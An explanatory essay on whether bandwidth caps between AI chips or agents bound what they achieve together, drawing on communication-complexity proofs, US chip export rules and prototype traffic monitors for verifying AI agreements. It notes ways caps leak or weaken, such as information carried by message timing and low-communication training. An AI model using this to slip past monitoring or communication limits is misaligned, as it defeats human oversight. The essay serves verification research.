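# Does Limiting Communication Between AI Components Limit What They Can Do Together?

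## What a bandwidth cap is and what it could bound

A bandwidth cap limits how many bits per second may pass between the components of an AI system. Many AI systems have components that compute on their own and exchange information as they go. Thousands of chips train a single language model together, and some models contain specialised sub-networks that run on separate machines. Companies also run teams of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, and these agents send one another messages. Researchers disagree about how a cap affects a system's combined capability, meaning what its components can achieve together. A cap may put some achievements out of reach, or it may only make them slower and more expensive.

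The answer matters to people who want to check whether governments and companies keep agreements about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes dividing a data centre's chips into small groups, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The groups could still run an existing model for its users, but they could not efficiently train a large new one together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise treats fast links between chips as a point where inspectors could enforce limits, because the most advanced systems can't be trained without them. But if a cap only makes training more expensive, a determined government might pay the extra money. Designers who hope to make a system safer by keeping its parts separate have a similar worry, that a limit might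 hinder the parts from working together without preventing it. Developers who train models want to know how little communication they need, because chips sit idle while they wait for data, as *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook on training with many chips, explains.

### What the components send

A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are chunks ranging from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The numbers each layer passes to the next are called activations.

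Training adds a second pass in the opposite direction. The training program compares the model's predictions with the text that followed, then works back through the layers to find how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. The result is the gradient, which holds one number per weight. The program uses it to adjust all the weights slightly, then repeats the process with a new batch of text.

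Gradients are the heaviest traffic. In data-parallel training, developers place a full copy of the model, called a replica, on each group of chips and give each replica a different share of the batch. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) describes the usual procedure: each replica computes a gradient from its share, the replicas average their gradients, and all make the same update, which keeps them identical. The gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so each averaging step moves an amount of data about the size of the model. Scher and Thiergart calculate the traffic for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits per number, each replica must send about 810 GB per batch and receive as much back. A batch took an estimated 6.2 seconds, so each replica needs about 131 GB per second in each direction.

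When developers split a model across several chips, activations pass between the chips. If the first layers are on one chip and the next layers are on another, the first chip sends the second a list of activations for every token. For Llama 3.1 405B, that list has 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB at 16 bits each. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which may sit on different chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, in which each token has about 7,000 activations per layer, and these travel to nine experts and back.

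Agents mostly exchange text. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of the programming tool Claude Code in which a lead agent delegates parts of a project to teammates, which research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating with one another. A thousand-word report from a teammate to the lead would be roughly 1,330 tokens. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, enough to identify any entry in a vocabulary of 128,000, so the report would take up less than 3 KB. The activations for a single token at one boundary between Llama's layers take up more than ten times as much space as the whole report.

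So the same cap can restrict some systems much more than others. A link limited to 1 MB per second can carry about 470,000 tokens of plain text per second, far more than a team of agents is likely to write, but it would need more than nine days to carry one Llama gradient.

### Rate, total, rounds and delay

"Limited communication" can refer to any of four quantities, and arguments about caps often slide from one to another.

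Bandwidth is the rate of data transfer, measured in bits per second. Engineers quote network speeds in bits and file sizes in bytes, which are eight bits each, so the units are easy to confuse. Scher and Thiergart suggest an illustrative cap of 1 megabit per second. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tests the idea on four chips and arrives at a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, which is eight times as high.

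A rate cap does not limit the total number of bits, because a slow link that never closes can carry any amount. A cap of 1 MB per second lets through about 86 GB in a day and more than 31,000 GB in a year. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also use an alert that fires when more than 2 GB crosses the link within an hour. That is stricter than the rate cap, which would allow 3.6 GB, but 48 GB can still cross every day without triggering it. Capping the total requires a fixed allowance that does not refill.

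The rate and total volume of traffic can also change by different amounts. In one test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model on two machines that synchronised only once every 500 steps, a form of low-communication training. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, a factor of a hundred. Peak traffic fell much less, from a steady 2 GB per second to bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second. Over a 1 MB per second link, the larger volume would take nearly four months to transfer and the smaller one about 28 hours.

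A round is one message in an exchange where each message may depend on those before it. An agent that sends one long report uses one round. An agent that asks thirty short questions, choosing each based on the last answer, may send fewer bits in total but uses sixty rounds, counting the replies. Some computations consist almost entirely of such dependent steps. In the calculation by Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 sends activations to the experts and collects the results in each of 61 layers, so each token it generates takes 122 sequential transfers.

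Delay, or latency, is the time a message takes to arrive, regardless of the link's bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues measured it for 64-byte messages. The delay was 2.8 microseconds at best over InfiniBand, a type of network that joins servers, and 3.33 microseconds over NVLink, which joins chips within a server, even though NVLink on those machines carried four times as much data per second. With a delay of 3 microseconds, the 122 sequential transfers needed for each token take less than half a millisecond. On a long-distance link with a delay of 50 milliseconds, they would take about six seconds, and adding bandwidth would not shorten that time.

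A rough formula ties the four together:

time spent communicating ≈ (rounds × delay) + (total bits ÷ bandwidth)

It overstates the wait somewhat, since developers have chips compute on some data while other data is in transit. A bandwidth cap affects only the second term. This helps explain why engineers choose different ways of dividing a model for different networks. Scher and Thiergart note that data-parallel training works well despite long delays, because the replicas communicate only twice per batch, whereas splitting the model by layers works better on low-bandwidth links.

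A rate cap does limit the total communication when there is a deadline, because components can exchange at most the bandwidth multiplied by the time allowed. Without a deadline, proving that a task needs a certain number of bits establishes only the minimum time the components need to exchange them.

### How fast real links are

These links differ in speed by a factor of more than a million. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for a home connection. The data-centre links that Zhao and colleagues describe run at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second. NVIDIA lists the last three generations of NVLink at 900, 1,800 and 3,600 GB per second per chip, counting both directions together. The table gives speeds in one direction, and its last column uses the gradient of Llama 3.1 405B as a yardstick.

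| Link | Speed, one way | Data carried in a day | Time to send 810 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 MB per second | 1 MB/s | 86 GB | 9.4 days |
| Home upload, 60 Mbit/s | 7.5 MB/s | 650 GB | 30 hours |
| Data-centre link, 400 Gbit/s | 50,000 MB/s | 4,300 TB | 16 seconds |
| Newest NVLink between chips | 1,800,000 MB/s | 156,000 TB | 0.45 seconds |

These figures assume that every link runs at full speed with no overhead. A cap of 1 MB per second is slower than an ordinary household connection, and imposing it on a data centre would slow the links there by a factor of 50,000 or more. Scher and Thiergart calculate that at the still lower rate of 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B onto the chips would take about 75 days, so they suggest opening a faster link from time to time for large transfers.

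### Three things "bound" can mean

Saying that a cap bounds what a system can do may mean that the cap makes some tasks impossible. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind in communication complexity. This field studies the fewest bits that parties must exchange to compute something that depends on an entire input when each party holds a different part of it. If a cap on the total number of bits is below that minimum, the parties can't complete the computation, whatever messages they choose. A cap on the rate alone only makes it impossible to finish the task within a certain time.

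A second meaning is that the system can do the same tasks, but takes longer or costs more. For example, Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3, with its experts spread over chips on links of 400 gigabits per second, could generate at most 67 tokens per second for a user. With links of 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200. These limits are theoretical, and real systems run slower. The slower links cut the maximum speed by a factor of about 18 but don't change which tokens the model would produce, so they reduce combined capability if it is measured by time taken, but not if it is measured by tasks solved.

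In practice, a bandwidth cap that slows training enough has much the same effect as a prohibition. Epoch AI estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights over home connections, with standard data-parallel methods, would take 5,000 years, because each of some 235,000 updates would take about eight days to synchronise. Such a run is not impossible, and developers can shorten it by synchronising less often or sending smaller messages. The proposals for verifying agreements also rely on making training impractically slow. Scher and Thiergart want their cap to slow training by about a hundredfold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that a violator could compensate by training for longer, but argue that a slowdown of that size is prohibitive. It would stretch a three-month run to 25 years, which is long enough for most purposes of a treaty, provided that nobody finds a way to train with much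 less traffic in the meantime.

The third meaning concerns the gain from combining, which is how much better the whole system does than its best single component working alone. A group of 128 chips behind a slow link can still train any model that its own computing power allows, a drawback that Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. The cap restricts the advantage of joining that group to a hundred others. Similarly, if the best agent in a team solves 60 of 100 problems alone and the full team solves 80, a cap on their messages can reduce the extra 20 but not the 60. A limit on the gain is therefore reassuring only if each component is weak enough to be safe on its own.

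The main views in the dispute correspond to these meanings. The first is that a cap can make a task impossible, and the best evidence for it is mathematical. The second is that caps only make the work slower or more expensive. Epoch AI comes close to this position on training over the internet. It expects methods that save bandwidth to keep bandwidth from limiting the scale of training any time soon, and sees gathering enough chips as the larger obstacle. The third view concerns the gain over the best single component, and holds that a cap's effect on it depends on how the task divides. A narrow link removes almost none of that gain when the pieces of work need little from one another, but may remove nearly all of it when every step needs what another component has just computed.

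## The case that caps bind: proofs from communication complexity

The strongest argument that caps bind comes from communication complexity, where researchers can often prove that a task is hard without assuming that some other problem is hard. Elsewhere in computing they usually rely on such an assumption, as Braverman (2022) explains in *Communication and information complexity*, and if it is false, someone may find a cleverer method. The theorems in communication complexity cover every possible way of exchanging messages, including ways that nobody has thought of, and they allow the parties unlimited computing power between messages. If a task requires a million bits to cross a link, more intelligent components will still need a million bits.

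### Two parties, each with half the input

*Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979) introduced the basic model. Two people, whom later authors call Alice and Bob, each hold a number that the other can't see. To answer a yes-or-no question that depends on both numbers, they send each other bits according to a protocol, a method they agreed on beforehand. Each message can depend only on the sender's own number and the messages so far. Each protocol is measured by the number of bits it uses on the worst pair of inputs, and the communication complexity of the task is the lowest such number among protocols that always give the right answer.

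Communication complexity measures only the bits that Alice and Bob exchange. They can compute for as long as they like, and Razborov, in *Communication Complexity*, also assumes that they trust each other completely and have a perfect channel. These assumptions all make the task easier, so real components, with finite computing power and imperfect links, need at least as many bits as Alice and Bob.

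Some questions require very little communication. In Yao's example, Alice and Bob want to know whether the sum of their two numbers is odd or even. Alice sends one bit to tell Bob whether her number is odd, and Bob then knows the answer. In Razborov's example, they want to know whether the sum is divisible by 2010. Alice sends the remainder of her number after division by 2010, which takes 11 bits, and Bob replies with a one-bit answer, so the total is 12 bits however large the numbers are.

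Alice can always send her whole n-bit input and let Bob reply with the one-bit answer, so no problem needs more than n + 1 bits of communication. The results that matter for bandwidth caps are about problems that need close to that many bits, where no protocol does much better than sending everything.

### Checking whether two files match

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits, such as a copy of a file, and want to know whether the two copies are identical. It is tempting to argue that they must compare the strings bit by bit and therefore need n bits. Razborov warns that this is not a proof, because the best protocol might do something that looks irrelevant until the very last message. Yao's argument avoids the problem by considering only the transcript, which is the full record of the messages:

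1. Suppose a protocol never uses more than c bits. It can then produce at most 2^c different transcripts.
2. Take two different strings, x and y. Suppose that the transcript when both parties hold x is the same as the transcript when both hold y.
3. Now give x to Alice and y to Bob. Alice starts as she would if both held x. Bob sees the message he would see if both held y, so he replies as he would in that case. Neither of them ever notices a difference, and they produce the same transcript again.
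4. That transcript ends with the answer "identical", which is now wrong. So each of the 2^n possible strings must have its own transcript for the case where both parties hold it.
5. At least one more transcript must end with "different". The protocol needs at least 2^n + 1 transcripts, and so c must be at least n + 1.

Two-bit strings, for example, form four matching pairs, so the protocol needs at least five transcripts, one for each matching pair and at least one for strings that differ. Two bits provide only four transcripts, so Alice and Bob need three bits. Researchers call the matching pairs a fooling set. They all have the same answer, but combining Alice's string from one pair with Bob's string from another produces a pair with the opposite answer.

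The minimum of n + 1 bits is what it takes to send the whole file, so parties who need certainty can't do better than that. They need far fewer bits if they accept a small chance of error. Suppose Alice and Bob can both see the same string of n random bits. Each of them looks at the positions where the random string has a 1, counts the 1s in their own string at those positions, and notes whether the count is odd or even. Alice sends her result, a single bit, and Bob compares it with his.

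If the files are identical, the results always match. If the files differ, the results match only half the time. At any position where the files differ, a random bit of 0 leaves both parties' counts unchanged, while a 1 switches exactly one party's count between odd and even. So whatever the other random bits are, one value of this bit makes the results match and the other makes them differ.

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) presents this protocol with two random strings, a version that sends two bits and misses a difference 25% of the time. Each extra bit halves the error, so forty bits bring it below one in a trillion, whatever the length of the files.

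Alice and Bob don't need to share the random string in advance. In a version that Razborov describes, each treats their file as the coefficients of a polynomial. Alice evaluates hers at a random point, divides the result by a prime between 3n and 6n, and sends Bob the point and the remainder. Bob checks whether his polynomial gives the same remainder at that point. For million-bit files, this takes at most 46 bits. Different files pass the test at most a third of the time, and repeating it with new random points makes the error as small as the parties like.

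A proof that applies only to protocols that never err gives little assurance that a cap would limit AI systems, which make mistakes anyway. The case that caps bind has to rest on tasks that require a lot of communication even when the parties can use randomness and are sometimes wrong.

### Looking for one item in common

The best-known task of this kind is set disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a list drawn from the same catalogue of n items, and they want to know whether any item is on both lists. Each list can be written as n bits, with a 1 for every item on it. A fooling-set argument again shows that a protocol without errors needs at least n bits of communication. The fooling set pairs each possible list for Alice with the list of every item not on it.

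In 1992, Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved that the communication required stays proportional to n even with shared randomness and a constant chance of error, and Razborov gave a simpler proof. Roughgarden calls this lower bound the one result to remember from the field, because researchers have used it to derive so many others.

The proof first removes the randomness. A randomised protocol is a random choice among deterministic protocols. If all of these err often on inputs drawn from some distribution, then the random mixture also errs often on average, so it must err often on at least one input. It is therefore enough to choose a hard distribution and study deterministic protocols on it.

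Razborov drew the lists so that each contains exactly a quarter of the catalogue. In three-quarters of cases the lists have nothing in common, and in the rest they share exactly one item. By the mixing argument in step 3 above, if two pairs of lists lead to the same transcript, the pairs made by swapping Bob's lists lead to it too. The pairs that lead to a given transcript therefore form a rectangle, which is every combination of certain lists for Alice with certain lists for Bob. The protocol must give the same answer for every pair in the rectangle.

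Razborov showed that unless a rectangle is exponentially small, a substantial share of its pairs have an item in common. A protocol that answers "nothing in common" for the whole rectangle is wrong about those pairs. To be usually right, a protocol must therefore divide the inputs into a number of rectangles that grows exponentially with n. Since c bits can distinguish at most 2^c rectangles, the number of bits must grow in proportion to n.

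The short fingerprints used to compare files don't work here. In Razborov's cases, two lists with nothing in common already differ in half of their positions, so Alice and Bob can't determine whether they share an item by learning that their lists differ.

A later proof treats disjointness as n small questions, each asking whether both parties have a particular item. Answering each question forces the parties to reveal some information about their lists, and these amounts add up. *From Information to Exact Communication* (Braverman, Garg and colleagues, 2012) used this approach to calculate the exact number of bits needed for large n. As the chance of error approaches zero, this number is about 0.4827n, slightly less than half the bits needed to send a whole list. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues calculated how much the constant falls when the parties tolerate more errors, and the drop is small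 when the error rate is small. Accepting rare errors saves only about half the bits for disjointness, whereas for file comparison it cuts a million bits to a few dozen.

Researchers extend the result to other tasks by showing that solving them would also solve disjointness. Suppose two agents each hold half of a website's visitor log and need to know how many times the most frequent visitor appears in the whole log. If no visitor appears twice in the same half, the answer is 2 when the halves share a visitor and 1 when they don't. Any protocol that finds the count therefore also solves disjointness, so it must use at least as much communication as disjointness requires. The same is true of a protocol that estimates the count within 20%, because the estimate still distinguishes 1 from 2. Roughgarden uses the same reasoning to prove how much memory a program needs to find the highest count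 in a stream of data.

### Removing one round

So far, Alice and Bob could exchange as many messages as they liked. In pointer chasing, the number of rounds matters a great deal. Each party has a table with n rows, and each row contains the number of a row in the other party's table. Alice looks up row 1 in her table, Bob looks up the row it points to in his, Alice looks up the row that one points to in hers, and so on for k steps. At the end, both must know where the chain leads.

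With k rounds this is easy, because the parties take turns announcing the next row number. If the tables have a million entries, a row number takes 20 bits, so a chain of ten steps takes 200 bits. Nisan and Wigderson proved in 1991 that if the parties have only k − 1 rounds and must never err, they need a number of bits roughly proportional to n, as long as the chain is short compared with the table. Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, gives a short proof with an explicit lower bound of n/8 bits. For the million-entry tables, cutting the exchange from ten messages to nine raises the communication needed from 200 bits to at least 125,000.

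The reason is that the party who sends the first message must now do so before knowing which row the other will ask about, so a short message can reveal little about most of the rows. Viola's proof uses this to remove the messages one at a time. The parties could drop the first message and still solve a slightly shorter chase on a large share of the possible tables. Repeating this step eventually leaves a party who has to name the end of the chain without receiving any messages, which is impossible.

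Randomness helps somewhat. In a protocol by Nisan and Wigderson, the parties first reveal a random sample of about 10n/k rows from each table. The chain will probably hit one of these rows, which lets the parties skip a message. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, proved that no protocol can do much better. With k − 1 rounds and some tolerance for error, the parties must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to n/k + k. For ten steps through million-entry tables, that is on the order of 100,000 bits. They also note that other researchers have used pointer chasing to derive limits on the transformer, the design behind most language models.

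Losing a round adds little communication when the chain is long. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* that once k exceeds the square root of n, which is 1,000 steps in this example, even unlimited rounds save the parties very little. The chase then takes a lot of communication simply because it has so many steps.

### From bits to seconds

To apply these results to a system with many components, draw a line that divides the components into two groups and treat each group as one party. Whatever happens inside a group is free. Suppose the links that cross the line carry at most b bits per second in total, counting both directions. Any method that completes the task in T seconds is then a two-party protocol that uses at most b × T bits. If C is the communication complexity of the task when the input is divided along that line, then:

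b × T ≥ C, and so T ≥ C ÷ b

This is the cut inequality. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) derives such limits for networks from the bounds for equality and disjointness. The line can go anywhere, so an analyst can try several and keep the one that gives the longest time.

C must be the figure for the error rate that the system can tolerate, as the file comparison example shows. And b must count everything the receiver can observe, including the timing of messages. Braverman and colleagues describe their best method for one of the small questions inside disjointness as a game show in which each party has a buzzer, and the exact moment when someone presses it conveys information. If a link limits the bits in each message but not when messages are sent, information can cross faster than the nominal rate.

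Suppose two agents are investigating fraud at a bank with a million accounts. One has a list of accounts with suspicious logins, and the other has a list of accounts with unusual payments. Each list is a million bits long, one bit per account, and the agents share a link of 1 kilobit per second. The table shows how long they need to answer various questions. The third row gives the time for the protocol described earlier, and the figures for items in common are based on the leading terms that Braverman and colleagues calculated for an error rate close to zero.

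| What the agents want to know | Bits | Time at 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Is the total number of flags odd or even? | 2 | 0.002 seconds |
| Are the lists identical? (no errors) | 1,000,001 | 17 minutes |
| Are the lists identical? (error below one in a trillion) | 41 | 0.04 seconds |
| Is any account on both lists? | 483,000 | 8 minutes |
| Is any account on both lists, if each has at most 1,000 accounts? | 2,900 | 3 seconds |
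| Which accounts are on both lists? | 1,492,000 | 25 minutes |

If the agents have one minute to find out whether any account is on both lists, the link can carry only 60,000 bits, about an eighth of what they need. Even far more capable agents would need a faster link, a longer deadline or shorter lists to finish in time.

The inequality doesn't account for delay, but a cap and a delay can together stop agents that neither would stop alone. Suppose the agents have 95 seconds to complete the ten-step pointer chase, and each message takes 10 seconds to arrive. They have time for only nine messages, which leaves 5 seconds for sending data, or 5,000 bits at 1 kilobit per second. If they must never err, they need at least 125,000 bits to finish in nine messages, so they can't do it. With an uncapped link, nine messages would be enough, because an agent could send its entire table. With another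 ten seconds, they could send a tenth message and would need only 200 bits.

At the speeds that researchers have proposed for verifying AI agreements, these bounds become much weaker. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the agents could find out in about 0.06 seconds whether any account is on both lists. The same question would occupy that link for a whole day only if each agent had a private list of about 180 GB. So a cap at that level could make a task impossible within a day only if the components hold very large amounts of information that the other side lacks and the answer depends on nearly all of it.

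### What the bounds assume

The proof for disjointness relies on lists chosen to be difficult. If each agent flagged accounts by tossing a coin, about 250,000 accounts would be on both lists, and the agents could safely answer "yes" without sending anything. Less trivial cases can also require little communication when the lists are independent, meaning that one reveals nothing about the other. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the communication needed then grows only with the square root of n, provided that the parties know in advance how the lists are drawn. For a million accounts, that is on the order of 1,000 bits. Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck found that if the lists share k bits of information, the communication needed in the hardest case grows with the square root of n(k + 1), so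 sharing 100 bits would raise it to the order of 10,000 bits.

It isn't clear which case fits real AI systems. Agents working on the same project usually hold closely related information, so they can't rely on the savings for independent lists. Also, not all lower bounds depend on specially chosen inputs. Mao and colleagues' lower bound for pointer chasing holds even when every entry in both tables is random.

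Structure that both sides know about can also make a hard question easy. Roughgarden gives an example in which Alice holds a group of people who all know one another and Bob holds a group in which nobody knows anybody else. Both have a complete record of who knows whom, and they want to find out whether anyone is in both groups. If someone in Alice's group knows fewer than half of the people, she names that person. If that person is also in Bob's group, they have their answer. Otherwise, they rule out everyone that person doesn't know. If Alice has nobody to name, Bob names someone in his group who knows at least half of the people, and unless that person is also in Alice's group, they rule out everyone that person knows. If neither can name anyone, the groups don't overlap. Each step eliminates at least half of the remaining people, so a population of a million takes at most about 20 steps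 and fewer than 1,000 bits. This is a special case of disjointness, which takes about 483,000 bits for arbitrary lists of the same length.

An approximate answer may also be enough. The fraud investigators could check 10,000 random accounts and estimate the share on both lists to within about one percentage point. This would take 10,000 bits, or ten seconds over their slow link. They would probably miss a single shared account, so whether a cap hinders them depends on whether they need to estimate the scale of the problem or find one particular case. Many tasks that people give AI systems have no exact definition of a correct answer, which makes it difficult to prove that they require any minimum amount of communication.

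The number of bits the agents must exchange also depends on how the input is divided between them. In the bank example, each agent has one kind of evidence about every account. If each agent instead had both kinds of evidence for half of the accounts, it could check its own half and send one bit to report whether it found a match. The total would fall from about 483,000 bits to two, even though the question and the data are the same. A designer who wants a cap to bind would therefore have to control how information is divided as well as how fast it moves.

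In Yao's model each party has unlimited computing power, so Alice and Bob communicate only because each lacks information that the other has. If both held the whole input, they wouldn't need to communicate at all. But AI developers often connect components because no single component can do enough computing alone. Two groups of chips might each store a full copy of the training data and still need to exchange gradients to share the work of training. The bounds for equality, disjointness and pointer chasing don't apply to that exchange, because either group could do all of the training itself, given enough time.

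## The case that caps bind: network limits and divided systems as safeguards

Proposals to use bandwidth caps as safeguards rely on engineering, because communication complexity sets no minimum on how much gradient data groups of chips must exchange. The cap must be low enough to make large training runs impractical but high enough to allow inference (running a finished model). Other researchers want to make teams of agents safer by splitting up the capabilities needed for a harmful act and controlling what passes between the parts.

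### A speed threshold in US chip rules

The United States has already used interconnect speed, the speed of the links between AI chips, to decide which chips companies may export. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Department of Commerce agency that administers US export controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence if it met both a minimum computing speed and a minimum transfer rate. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest of the rule, gives the minimum transfer rate as 600 GB per second over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. That figure counts both directions together and excludes traffic to the chip's working memory.

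A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could keep the computing speed and slow the links. Nvidia did this for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained V3 on one of the resulting chips, the H800.

The figures for Llama 3.1 405B suggest why slower links did so little to prevent training. The 128 chips that hold a replica share its 131 GB per second of gradient traffic, so each sends about 1 GB per second. A chip just under the US threshold could send nearly 300 times as much. Fast links matter more when several chips divide the work of a single layer, so the slower links were still a disadvantage.

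The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition a year later. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cites public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. The legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that officials had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the think tank CSIS, says that the interconnect condition was too easy to game and that the 2022 approach had relied too heavily on the specifications of individual chips.

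In the 2023 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells a commenter that it is keeping the transfer-rate condition for the most advanced chips, but the new entry for those chips contains no such condition. A threshold of 150 GB per second remains only in an entry for less powerful chips, where it had been since 2022, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*.

The new entry relies on computing power instead. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is enough to require a licence. Chips with lower scores also need one if they have enough computing power per square millimetre. The agency added this second test so that buyers couldn't match a restricted chip by combining many smaller ones. Export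 Compliance Daily reported that the new thresholds covered Nvidia's chips with slower links.

The rules have since begun to cover bandwidth again, this time between a chip and its own memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now considers licences for China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The bandwidth limit affects how fast each chip works, but it doesn't restrict how many chips can work together.

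The 2022 rule governed which chips companies could sell and put no limit on the traffic between chips in a working data centre, so this history doesn't show that caps fail to bind. The rule's threshold was also about 300,000 times as high, in each direction, as the 1 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

### From single chips to fixed sets

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips, and offered an example. A product might contain up to 256 AI chips with fast links to one another, but communicate with the outside at no more than 1 GB per second in at least one direction. Each chip could store a secret key in tamper-proof hardware and use it to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. Such products might then be exempt from the export controls, because their owners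 could train small and medium-sized models but not the largest ones.

In a report for the research organisation RAND, Kulp and colleagues (2024) developed this into a "fixed set", a small group of approved chips that communicate quickly with one another and only slowly with any others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit them with introducing the mechanism, although the agency's request for comments came first.

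Building such a limit into the chips themselves is still a distant prospect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working, and puts chip-level networking limits in the lowest category, "speculative". It rates limits in the equipment around the chips as near-term, meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

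Scher and Thiergart chose external equipment for their groups of 128 chips. Because they want each group's outside link to carry only text, they could set the cap 8,000 times lower than the 1 GB per second in the agency's example. They expect engineers could have such a system ready in less than two years, with physical inspections and cameras to check that the groups have no other connections.

### Finding room for a cap

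During inference, a group of chips only has to receive text from users and send text back. Scher and Thiergart take their figures from Meta's tests, in which 16 chips running Llama 3.1 405B read about 5,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB per second at 17 bits per token. Writing is slower, so output needs only about 17 KB per second. Standard training needs 131 GB per second, about 1.5 million times as much as reading.

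A cap just below 131 GB per second would not stop low-communication training. Scher and Thiergart multiply the savings from several published experiments and assume that these methods could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB per second. Their illustrative cap of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second is about a hundred times lower, but still slightly above what inference needs. They describe the adjustment as rough and a large source of error, since savings from separate experiments may not multiply.

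The cap must also work if a developer splits one enormous model by layers, so that the links carry activations instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider a model with 5,000 activations per token whose layers are divided among 128 groups. At 16 bits per activation, a 1 megabit per second link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second. Even if compression let the link carry a hundred times as many tokens, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

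Sarbakysh and Moskvin make the same comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient takes up 1.34 TB. Each group of chips sends that much and receives that much at every training step, and they assume that a step takes about ten seconds. The total is roughly 270 GB per second, which they simplify to 10^11 bytes per second. For inference, they assume that each chip handles up to 10,000 tokens per second and that each token takes two bytes. A group of 72 chips then needs:

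72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second

They simplify this to 10^6, which leaves a gap of about 100,000 between training and inference. The table shows both estimates, counting training traffic in one direction only.

| One group of chips | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running the model | 128 | 72 |
| Tokens per second per chip | about 310 | up to 10,000 |
| Traffic for inference | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
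| Traffic for standard training | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Training divided by inference | 1,500,000 | 93,000 |

Training traffic is almost the same for both models, but the gap between training and inference traffic is about 16 times narrower for DeepSeek-R1, because each chip handles far more text. The gap, which is the room available for a cap, can shrink as developers learn to train with less traffic and as inference gets faster. A group running DeepSeek-R1 at the full assumed speed would already need slightly more than 1 MB per second. Compression could restore some of the room, since Scher and Thiergart expect compressed text to take up far less than 17 bits per token.

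### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link. A small program on each machine counted the data going in and out and sent the totals to a server, which raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold. The program recorded only how much data moved, so it revealed nothing about users' messages. Another team, Amodo, built a similar limiter with dedicated network processors at about the same time.

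The researchers first ran two ordinary training jobs, one on a version of Llama with 8 billion weights and one on a small mixture-of-experts model. Both jobs sent an average of 2 to 3 GB per second between the machines. The researchers then ran inference for text, images and short videos. Text requests produced about 10 KB per second, and images produced the most traffic, peaking at about 700 KB per second. Videos are larger files, but the chips took so long to generate each one that the traffic came in widely spaced bursts.

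Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit of 1 MB per second is above all of this inference traffic and at least 2,000 times below the training traffic. Image traffic peaked close to the limit at one request every two seconds, so a server handling twice as many requests might exceed it. They therefore suggest adjusting the limit to the work each cluster does. Inspectors could check a model's weights on a trusted server before allowing a faster transfer to load it.

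The hardest test was the low-communication training run. The monitor still detected it easily, because the run's bursts were at least 15,000 times the average for text inference.

Detecting a training run is easier than preventing one, though. The experiments measured how much traffic each job produced, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin give no training times under the 1 MB limit. Based on their figures for DeepSeek-R1, sending one gradient over a 1 MB link would take an estimated 15 days, while an ordinary training step takes ten seconds. If the machines synchronised only once every 500 steps, as in the test, each 15-day transfer would follow about 83 minutes of computing, and training would be roughly 270 times slower than normal.

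The same limit is much weaker with the more efficient methods that Scher and Thiergart assume. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then need 13.1 MB per second, so a 1 MB-per-second link would slow it only about thirteenfold, and a three-month run would take a little over three years. Their own cap is an eighth as high and would slow training about a hundredfold. That difference could decide whether a determined government would accept the delay.

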